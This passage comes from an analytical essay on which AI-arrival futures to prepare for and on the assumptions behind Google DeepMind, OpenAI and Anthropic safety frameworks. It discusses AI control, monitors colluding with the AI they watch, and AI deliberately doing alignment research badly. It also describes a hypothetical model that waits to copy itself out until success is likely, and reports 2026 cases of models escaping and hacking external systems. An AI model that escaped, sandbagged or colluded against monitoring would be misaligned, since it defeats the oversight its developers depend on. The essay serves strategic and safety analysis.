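| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

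Two large effects nearly cancel out in the first row. Taylor estimates that if the United States gains a decisive lead over everyone else, the chance of a coup is 22% in the 2027 world and 10% in the 2035 world, where slower progress gives people more warning. The chance of an American lead also falls, from 85% to 55%. But the chance of a Chinese lead rises from 10% to 30%, and Taylor thinks about half of those cases would end with a tiny group in control. The total risk is therefore about 24% in the 2027 world and 21% in the 2035 world.

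On Taylor's figures in the last row, a saved future is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is worth 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or about 1.55 times as much. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. This comparison leaves out how likely each world is. A planner who thinks the 2035 world is twice as likely should prefer to work on the 2027 world only if that would cut risk there by more than 2.6 to 3.1 points.

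(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. The correction cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75, which doesn't change the order.)

Nearly all of the difference behind the 1.3 and 1.5 ratios comes from the third and fourth rows. If those rows were the same for 2027 and 2035, the ratios would shrink to 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor calls these figures "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the fourth row. Both accept that on another day they might easily have found the 2027 world more valuable. They initially expected the latest date to look best, and changed their minds mainly after thinking about China. The result also depends on the assumption that only near-best futures have much value. Someone who thinks most futures without takeover or tyranny would be fairly good should expect a ratio close to 1.

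This correction is modest, so it could outweigh a small advantage in how much risk a project removes, but not one as large as the tenfold difference in Cotton-Barratt's first model. The estimates matter more for choosing between reducing takeover risk and improving the future if there is no takeover. If takeover has a 20% chance, then raising the chance of a near-best future, given no takeover, by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting takeover risk by 3.8 points on Taylor's 2027 figures. On MacAskill's figures, it is worth as much as cutting the risk by 18 points, because he thinks a future without takeover is much less likely to be near-best.

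### Researchers, funders and a small charity

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field could beat the break-even point in the 2027 world. They advise these people to focus on early arrival. That world would be short of skilled people rather than money, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with no time to hire or train anyone. So funders who want to reduce takeover risk should aim closer to 2035.

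Waiting also lets resources grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow by a factor of between 2.1 and 6 over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. If AI systems can eventually do the research under human control, a funder could pay to run as many of them as its budget allowed.

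Growth like that is far from certain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* named the FTX Foundation as one of two major funders and estimated that the community's funding was growing by 37% a year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the foundation lost its money. The paper had concluded that funders should probably be spending more right away, which would have been good advice in this one case.

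The charity is small enough to fund a few experienced researchers without running out of good ones, so the argument about tens of billions hardly applies to it. Its directors should worry more about whether those researchers would have done the same work with other funding.

For people trying to improve the future after takeover has been avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend the 2045 world, because takeover is less likely there and such work is therefore more likely to matter. By then, more people will have worked on the danger, and slower progress gives them longer to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. They also acknowledge reasons the risk could be higher in 2045. Today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to teach human values, while models built with a later method might not be. Safety specialists also have close ties to the leading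 companies now, and would probably lose influence if a government or China took over AI development.

How much the extra years improve safety depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. In the model, if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, the danger halves every 2.9 months. If real research were even roughly that productive, the eight years between 2027 and 2035 would make an enormous difference. But nobody knows the true rate, and if it is very low, later AI may be nearly as dangerous as early AI.

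The most valuable future to prepare for therefore depends on the job. It is close to the near scenario for an experienced safety researcher, about a decade away for a large funder worried about takeover, and further off for someone trying to prevent tyranny. Only the researcher can use similarity to the present to estimate where effort changes most.

### Ord's century of possible dates

MacAskill and Taylor left aside how likely each date is, but Ord addresses this in "Broad Timelines", an essay for Forethought. He forecasts when AI will be doubling the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were bad, because he wants to know the deadline for having any effect. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 2029 to about 2126, with about a 10% chance on either side.

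The spread is wide partly because well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe most of the others are wrong, and Ord sees no good reason to be that confident. Individual forecasters' ranges are wide too. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forecasts can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

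In Ord's picture of 2035, an investment bubble may have burst and wiped out today's leading AI companies. Unemployment may be above 10%, and public opinion of AI may be correspondingly negative. China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. People who warned of upheaval from AI may have lost their audience because so many years had passed without it.

This favours work that doesn't depend on present conditions. Ord advises people to be more open to ideas that couldn't succeed in today's politics and less keen on ones tailored to today's companies. They should be slower to bend their principles to please whoever is in charge, and slower to issue warnings that would discredit them if AI took longer. They could also spend less time on the daily AI news. (A researcher preparing for 2027 needs that news rather badly, which shows how far apart the two kinds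 of work are.)

It also favours projects that take years to produce results, such as founding an organisation, doing basic research or rising through a government department. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. In his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that the danger of being overtaken by AI could reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth, or even half. That hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

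Ord's guess of a tenfold advantage is plausible, but his examples are all projects that succeeded. Many new organisations and books achieve very little, and a fair estimate would have to include them. Ord also accepts that the present neglect of safety work sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### Does work for early AI carry over?

In March 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, replied under the essay. He agreed that people should take a wide range of dates seriously, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Part of the disagreement is about probability. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gives about a 20% chance within five years to a milestone that would probably come somewhat later than full automation.

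Greenblatt also repeats the usual claims about leverage, including that it is higher in riskier worlds. On the logistic curve, however, extra danger reduces leverage once success is less likely than failure. His more original argument is about transfer, meaning how much of a plan's value remains if a different future happens. He expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones and generally do little harm there, while work aimed at long timelines helps less if AI comes early.

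Ord's example of a town beside a volcano shows why this might be true. If the volcano could erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan. If the town has ten years, it can build earthworks to divert the lava. The evacuation plan would still save lives in ten years, but half-finished earthworks would be no use next year. However, the plan won't save any houses, and if the council spends every year improving it, the town will have no earthworks when the lava arrives.

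There is very little evidence on how well AI safety work transfers. Greenblatt states an expectation and cites no data. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, Cotton-Barratt planned a later project to estimate nearsightedness by looking at how people in the past had proposed to deal with future challenges. That is the right kind of test, and somebody could test transfer in a similar way by scoring how much of each safety plan from 2016 or 2022 is still useful.

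In both cases already described, the general parts of the preparation lasted better than the detailed parts. The general advice in Britain's influenza strategy carried over to Covid, but its specific measures failed, and confidence in the strategy may have discouraged people from preparing for anything else. In Karnofsky's plan for Magma, the tests for strange behaviour have lasted better than the help for human judges. This pattern counts against Greenblatt's claim, because detail is a large part of what makes short-timeline work effective.

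People can probably adapt to a different timeline more easily than plans can. MacAskill and Taylor point out that direct work on early AI builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Work meant for long timelines can also help on short ones once it has had time to mature. The field of AI governance took years to grow, but its practitioners would be available if transformative AI arrived in 2028. So the asymmetry applies to projects that start today, and it doesn't show that earlier long-term projects were a mistake. Long-term projects that people start now may also be very useful to planners in 2036.

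Some short-timeline work could also do harm later. For example, export controls might speed up China's chip industry, and people who warn loudly about 2027 might lose their credibility by 2030. Greenblatt says people should watch for such effects but thinks they are usually small.

The charity's original figures already include this asymmetry. A third of the researchers' value transfers to the later world, and none of the students' value transfers to the earlier one. At a 30% chance of early AI, the researchers would have to do 7.4 points of good in the later world, instead of 2, to match the students, which is more than the 6 points they do in the world they are preparing for. At a 50% chance, they would need only 4 points, or two thirds of the 6. High transfer can therefore settle a close choice, but it can't make up for a large difference in probability or payoff.

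Planners also disagree about which work counts as preparation for early AI. One reader of Forethought's essay doubted Ord's view that specialists already hedge strongly against early AI. The reader thought too many of them were trying to solve alignment and too few to gain time, though alignment research is least likely to succeed when time is short. If that is right, some of the work people count as preparation for early AI depends on AI arriving somewhat later.

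### How much the multipliers decide

Delaney, who thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are slightly stronger, suggests aiming at the 30th percentile, the date by which a planner puts the chance of arrival at 30%. That is around early 2029 for Greenblatt and roughly 2033 for Ord. Under this rule, Greenblatt would prepare for a world much like today's, while Ord would prepare for one that may have different leading companies and a different American president.

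Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) has a more explicit method. Levin argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many of these will come before or after AI reaches any given level of ability. Greenblatt, for instance, gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028, but in conversation with Levin he endorsed assigning only about 15% of the total importance to the years before 2029. He put 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later.

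Levin then adjusts for leverage. Work in worlds where the decisions come before 2029 counts three times as much as work in the middle periods, because fewer people are involved and the situation is easier to foresee. Work in worlds after 2036 counts a third as much. The adjusted weights are 15 × 3 = 45, 25, 20 and 40 ÷ 3 = 13.3, which total 103.3. Dividing each by the total gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the last period now has the smallest weight instead of the largest.

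The multipliers come from a 2024 survey inside Levin's organisation that asked a slightly different question, and Levin says they may well be totally wrong. The table keeps the same beliefs about importance and changes only the multipliers. All rows except the first two are invented.

| Multiplier before 2029 | Multiplier after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
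| 1 | 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 75% | 13% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 18% | 14% | 57% |

Someone working on the long-run quality of the future might choose a weighting like the last row after reading MacAskill and Taylor. It puts about a tenth of the weight on the next two years, compared with three quarters in the row above, although both rows are based on the same beliefs about when things will happen.

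Levin's example is a master's degree in public policy. A student would spend 2027 and 2028 on it and then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. With no adjustment for leverage, starting work at once is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points and taking the degree is worth 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is the better choice. With a multiplier of 3 on the first period, starting at once is worth 90 points and the degree is still worth 63.

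The two options tie at a multiplier of 1.2. Work in the next two years plausibly has at least that much extra leverage, given how few people are doing it, so Levin's conclusion could hold even if the assumed multiplier of 3 is much too high. But the break-even multiplier is also sensitive to other assumptions in the example. If the degree still made the student 10% more effective after 2036, and work in that period counted in full, the break-even multiplier would rise to about 1.5. If work done in 2027 and 2028 also improved later decisions by 7%, the degree would be the worse option even with no multiplier.

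A large enough payoff can still outweigh the multiplier. With Levin's factor of 3, a degree that more than doubled the student's yearly effectiveness would be worth taking. The same arithmetic applies to Ord's long projects. A project slightly better than the alternative should give way to work that helps now, while one several times better should usually go ahead.

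## What AI companies' safety frameworks assume

An AI company has less choice about which years to prepare for than a student deciding on a master's degree, because it trains new models all the time and needs rules for the next one now. It publishes these rules as a safety framework, which sets the safeguards its AI must have based on what the AI can do. Each rule depends on assumptions about the future, even if the company never states them. For example, if Magma promises to test its models for dangerous abilities every six months, it is assuming that no model will go from harmless to dangerous in less time than that.

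A reader can work out what future a safety framework assumes by asking what the company assumes will stay the same, which dangers it leaves for later, and what event would make its rules useless. The answers are often in the procedural parts of the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including a timetable for testing models, conditions for halting development and arrangements for updating the policy. The timetable shows how fast the company expects its models to improve, and the halting conditions show what it fears. The arrangements for updates show whether a particular event would force a revision or whether the company will revise the policy when it sees fit.

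### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind is the easiest company to read this way, because Shah and colleagues set out the assumptions behind its approach in 2025 and explained what follows from each. The AI they have in mind would do at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume that:

1. **The current paradigm will continue.** If AI still acquires its abilities through learning and search, developers need an accurate way to judge whether each of its actions is good or bad.
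2. **AI will not stop improving at human level.** People will eventually be unable to judge its work unaided, so AI has to help. Two copies of a model might, for instance, look for flaws in each other's answers in front of a human judge.
3. **Timelines are uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible.** Companies may need safeguards at short notice, so researchers should concentrate on ones that fit today's training process.
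4. **Progress may accelerate once AI does the research.** People may then have very little time to react, so AI may have to take on some of the safety work too.
5. **Progress will be roughly continuous relative to inputs.** Researchers can test their methods on each generation of models, and need to prepare only for the next few increases in scale.

The first and last of these assumptions narrow the range of futures, while the other three widen it because the plan has to work even if AI arrives early, passes human level and improves very quickly. Google DeepMind is therefore preparing for a future in which AI is built with methods like today's but may progress faster. The plan also depends little on who governs or which company leads, partly because Shah and colleagues leave governance out, though they consider it at least as important as the technical work. In this respect it is closer to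 Christiano's prosaic alignment than to Karnofsky's Magma scenario.

They defend the first assumption only for the period up to about 2030, and consider two ways it could be wrong. Today's methods might stop working, or something better might replace them. They argue against the methods failing because more computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven progress for decades, these improvements can plausibly continue at their past rates for about five years, and they will probably still bring useful gains. They argue against the methods being replaced because today's methods have a large head start in expertise and money, steady progress gives companies little reason to pay for alternatives, and no mature alternative looks nearly as promising.

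These arguments have held up so far, though the fourth assumption weakens the ones about replacement. A company may not want to pay human researchers to explore an unpromising method, but it could explore hundreds if AI systems make research cheap. The more AI automates research, the less today's methods benefit from their head start.

Preferring safeguards that fit the current training process could also mean missing out on stronger guarantees. Shah and colleagues accept that some slower work could offer these, such as formal methods (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended) and basic research into how neural networks learn. They think this work deserves investment but shouldn't be the main approach of a company that may need its safeguards soon. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz replies that it would be a major mistake for everyone to give up on longer-term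 work. He would like universities to do it but thinks they are too slow and too cautious, so he sees a rich company like Google as a good place for some of it.

### The dangers Google leaves for later

For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That approach doesn't work for a harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation because they couldn't learn from a first mistake. But research on a danger that nobody has seen may produce useless or unnecessary safeguards.

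Their compromise is to work now on dangers that could come from foreseeable improvements in AI, and to defer the rest until there is more evidence. The work they would do now covers superhuman abilities that are only moderately beyond those of the people supervising the AI. They would defer work on superintelligence, because it would probably have abilities that nobody can yet describe. They would also defer work on AI systems that improve themselves by editing their own weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, instead of by doing research much as people do.

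Shah and colleagues also defer goal drift, the danger that a system which keeps learning in use will change its goals. Their reason was that models in early 2025 were much worse than people at learning a new skill from a few examples, and the models' designs limited how much step-by-step reasoning they could do. They thought this was unlikely to change without a significant new idea, but Mowshowitz suspected that they were already wrong. Either way, this deferral depends on a weakness in the models of the time, so it needs checking more often than the others. Shah and colleagues advise people to keep measuring how well AI learns new skills. This measurement is a signpost, an observation named in advance that would show a planning assumption no longer holds, but they don't give a level at which the deferral should end.

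Continuity makes deferral reasonable because, if abilities grow without large jumps, a deferred danger should be visible before it arrives. But somebody must then have time to deal with it. For superintelligence, Shah and colleagues hope to use bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already aligned design and align the next ones better than people could.

Bootstrapping needs an AI that tries its best at alignment research as well as doing no harm. Suppose Magma can't tell whether its AI shares its aims, but guards it so closely that it can't cause a disaster. Those safeguards won't make the AI try its best, and the staff may not notice if it deliberately does the research badly, because new research is hard to check. Magma's precautions might therefore be good enough for this year's model but still leave the company with no way to handle the danger it postponed. Mowshowitz recalls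 that people in the field once wanted above all to avoid giving AI this task, because it requires such reliable alignment to begin with. He says nothing has changed except that they seem to have run out of practical alternatives.

Shah and colleagues expect their approach to fail mildly if progress stalls but badly if a new paradigm takes over. A new paradigm is therefore a much greater concern, because the company would have to start again while its systems were still improving.

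### Mowshowitz on continuity

Mowshowitz praises Google for publishing its assumptions and accepts the first four, though he is less confident than the company about the first. He calls the fifth "scary as all hell". He says GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly large jumps from the outside, and he expects more once AI is improving AI.

He also thinks that smooth progress in ability can produce sudden changes in behaviour. Suppose a model has the goal of copying itself to an outside computer. While staff would catch it nine times out of ten, it has good reason not to try. If its chance of success rises steadily to 90%, it may try for the first time, and its past good behaviour will have given staff no warning.

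Samuel Albanie and his coauthors argue that large research efforts make jumps in AI progress less likely. Thousands of people working on AI split the task into many smaller problems. If all of these must be solved, solving one still leaves progress held up by the next. If one solution can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With 100 equal and independent contributions, for example, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single contribution does. The argument is weaker if one idea helps with all the problems at once, as happened when reasoning models arrived. Albanie and his coauthors accept that a new training technique could produce a jump even within the current paradigm, but they think it unlikely.

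They also searched for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematics word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test chosen because language models were bad at it. Each model was trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as its predecessor. They admit that researchers tend to find a smoother measure of an ability only after the ability has appeared.

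Evidence since then mostly supports the contributors, because general measures of AI ability have risen faster but without any large jump. It doesn't settle the point about behaviour, since those measures cover what a model can do and not what it will choose to do. Mowshowitz's modest proposal is to keep planning mostly for continuous progress, but also to plan for an experiment that produces something far more capable than anyone expected. The plan would set out in advance who can raise the alarm and what happens next, because the people involved will be under heavy pressure not to stop. It would cost little compared with the rest of Google's research and would be valuable even if a jump is unlikely.

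### Four is less than six

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. A threshold works only if the company learns that a model is approaching it in time to act. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, shows how this warning depends on gradual progress, because it specified numbers for both the testing interval and the safety margin.

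Anthropic tested its models whenever their "effective compute" (the computing power used for training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would raise the alarm about a model with only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. Suppose Magma follows the same rules and its models will become dangerous at 600 units. The alarm should then go off at 100. If Magma tests a model at 90 units and the alarm doesn't go off, it must test again by 360, when the alarm will go off with the model still well short of 600. Because four is less than six, no model can go from below the alarm level to above the threshold between two tests.

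The guarantee fails if ability jumps. If a model with 250 units can suddenly do what the staff expected only from one with 700, it will cross the threshold before the next test. A wider margin would help, and Shah and colleagues say more generally that the margin has to be wider when progress is less predictable. If progress is too unpredictable, the margin would have to be wider than any company could maintain.

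Acceleration causes a different problem, because the buffer is defined in computing power but Magma needs time. Anthropic illustrates a normal pace of progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, Magma would take nearly ten months to get from 100 units to 600. At twice the rate of progress, an 81-fold increase each year, it would take about five months. If new safeguards take six months to build, the buffer is wide enough only at the slower pace.

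In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also began to allow six months instead of three for improvements made after the main training, since frequent tests had left its staff too little time for thorough ones. Both reasons are sensible, but if Anthropic doesn't know how large its margin should be, it can't be sure the margin it has is large enough.

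Under its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the earlier illustration, effective compute triples in six months at the normal pace and grows ninefold at double the pace, more than the old buffer would have covered. Anthropic therefore also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Even at double the pace, effective compute grows only about 1.4-fold in 30 days, so the time staff take to reach that conclusion matters more.

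### Acceleration as a threshold

Anthropic also treats acceleration as a danger in itself. One of its thresholds requires much stronger precautions if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. In that case, automated research must plausibly be a large part of the reason for the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

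This kind of threshold is useful because the company is watching for the failure of an assumption behind its other rules, but it is hard to apply. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times, which is just below the threshold. The confidence interval extends well to both sides of the threshold, so a careful outside measurement couldn't show whether Anthropic had met the main condition.

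In July 2026 Anthropic also addressed a hypothetical case in which easy improvements are running out and progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI tools have kept it steady. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI is responsible for half the progress. It argues that if the two effects have cancelled out so far, they may well continue to do so. That forecast is reasonable, but it assumes that the present trend will continue. If the slowdown from other causes ended, progress could double without any further improvement in the tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define.

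### OpenAI's gradual picture

In its 2025 statement "How we think about safety and alignment", OpenAI explained that it had once imagined artificial general intelligence as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A company that expects such a moment can only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were far more dangerous than they look. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now seems harmless. By 2025, it saw the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. Under this view, a company can release each system, see how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next one.

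OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) points out that people had for decades treated the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse like a human, as a milestone, and that daily life went on much as before when AI passed it. This shows that society can absorb a large advance without much disruption. But it is weak evidence about other advances, because a machine can't do much damage just by holding a conversation. It could do far more if it were able to break into most computer systems.

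OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's main rules and defines two levels of danger. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis of its own approach.

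The two levels make sense if a model becomes dangerous in the hands of customers before it becomes dangerous to its own developers. On that assumption, the company can treat the laboratory as a safe place to study the model until it reaches Critical.

### Two pauses in 2026

The laboratory turned out to be less safe than the frameworks assumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for changing course. A model under test had broken out and hacked into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and started preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach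 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work.

A month later, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Both events are consistent with OpenAI's assumption that progress is gradual. Its models had been getting better at hacking for some time, and the company had expected them to reach the Critical level. The assumption that failed was that a model stays where its developers put it while they test it. OpenAI had worked out in much more detail what a model should be allowed to do after release than what it might do before. A reader looking only for assumptions about the speed of progress would have missed this one, because it seemed too obvious to need defending.

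On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run on their most advanced models. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear power stations. But it doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complications. If so, the lessons from one system are only a partial guide to the next, which qualifies the picture from 2025.

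OpenAI then said in October that it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives a fuller account and describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

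The halt system is close to the alarm plan that Mowshowitz asked Google for. It doesn't depend on a forecast, so it could help after a jump, during rapid acceleration or with an unfamiliar kind of model. But it only works if somebody notices the problem and is willing to give the order, and stopping the output doesn't affect anything the model has already sent elsewhere.

OpenAI has also asked other companies to adopt shared limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show at each threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity has the advantage of being highly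 predictable, as GPT-4 showed, but the other tests would have to detect any dangerous ability that appeared suddenly while perplexity improved at its usual pace.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic published "Core Views on AI Safety" in March 2023, before it had a scaling policy. The essay sorted futures by how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and the social effects of automation. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, but a great deal of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more intelligent than they are, so they should not build one.

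These scenarios correspond roughly to the easy, middling and hard worlds in the earlier table, except that the table's hard world still had a 5% chance of success. Anthropic didn't claim to know which scenario was real, but it expected its safety research to matter most in the intermediate one. In the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to collect evidence that the problem couldn't be solved and persuade the world to stop.

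The scenarios call for opposite actions, but Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until somebody built very powerful AI. It concluded that it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. Its first scaling policy fitted this caution fairly well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

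Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reasoning matches Magma's inaction risk: if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This assumes that competition will go on much as it does now and that no government will make everyone stop together, which is an assumption more about politics than technology.

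The policy has two exceptions. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The first exception would rarely apply while the leading companies are as closely matched as they have been this year. The second requires strong evidence about every such competitor, so one secretive or careless company would rule it out. In cases between these two, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one.

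Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page, but the company had started to act on concerns that go beyond it. In October it announced that it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic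 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These steps fill a gap in any system of thresholds, which sets rules for what to do when a model reaches a certain level but doesn't limit how quickly a company may approach that level. A pause on releases only partly fills the gap, because it doesn't by itself slow the research a company does with its own models. Anthropic says this research could make every other danger on its list develop very quickly.

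### Worst cases inside gradual plans

All three companies expect AI abilities to grow gradually, but they are much less trusting about how people and AI systems might use those abilities.

Shah and colleagues propose AI control as Google's second line of defence, which treats the AI like an employee who may be a spy. Any argument that the monitoring works must allow for the possibility that the AI systems doing it are colluding with the AI they monitor. Staff who test the safeguards by attacking them get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may try much harder than they do.

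Anthropic recommends that the whole industry plan with similar pessimism for AI that can automate research. Anthropic says a developer should show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, couldn't do much harm. The developer should also consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence, since by then they may be doing much of the safety analysis.

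Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company began planning as if each new model could pose a "High" risk. A company that does this no longer needs tests to show exactly when a model crosses the High threshold, so a jump from just below it to just above it does no harm. However, some harmless models get safeguards they don't need, and a jump all the way to Critical would still be dangerous.

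This division mostly follows Shlegeris's distinction. The companies assume the worst about opponents, who would look for weak points, but not about the course of progress, which no opponent controls.

The pessimistic parts of these frameworks still depend on the parts that assume gradual progress. A company can often argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this argument was appropriate for the models of 2025 but might soon stop being true. Once a model could cause severe harm, the company must instead show that its supervision would catch harmful behaviour, and it needs to have built and tested that supervision beforehand. After a large jump in capabilities, a company could lose the first argument before it was ready to make the second.

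Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends on a similar assumption. One of its arguments that current models don't have severe hidden faults is that earlier models didn't seem to have them. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide when Anthropic most needed a good one.

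The companies have said much less about what would make them rewrite their plans than about what would make them add safeguards. Shah and colleagues describe events that would force a rethink but give no measurements that would show one had happened. OpenAI revised its rules after its models had escaped. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, mostly to clarify definitions and procedures. Its thresholds trigger safeguards and reviews rather than a new policy.

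| Company | Future assumed | Left for later | What leads to a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2025 approach) | Today's methods continue; progress may be very fast but has no large jumps relative to inputs | Superintelligence, goal drift, AI that edits its own weights | A new paradigm or a large general jump, with no set measurement for either |
| OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework* and 2026 changes) | A series of steadily more capable systems; since August 2026, also models that may escape during research | Safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft; the exact shared thresholds | So far, escapes by its own models and early signs of a Critical ability |
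| Anthropic (policy version 3.4) | Rapid progress among competitors who may not hold back | Tests for automated research outside AI, such as weapons and energy; detailed safeguards for future models | The company's judgement; no set event |

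## Dividing effort and revising the choice

AI companies have to decide how to divide effort among possible futures today, and what should lead them to change that division later. The rules described so far disagree about the first decision, and applying them all to one case shows why.

### One case, three answers

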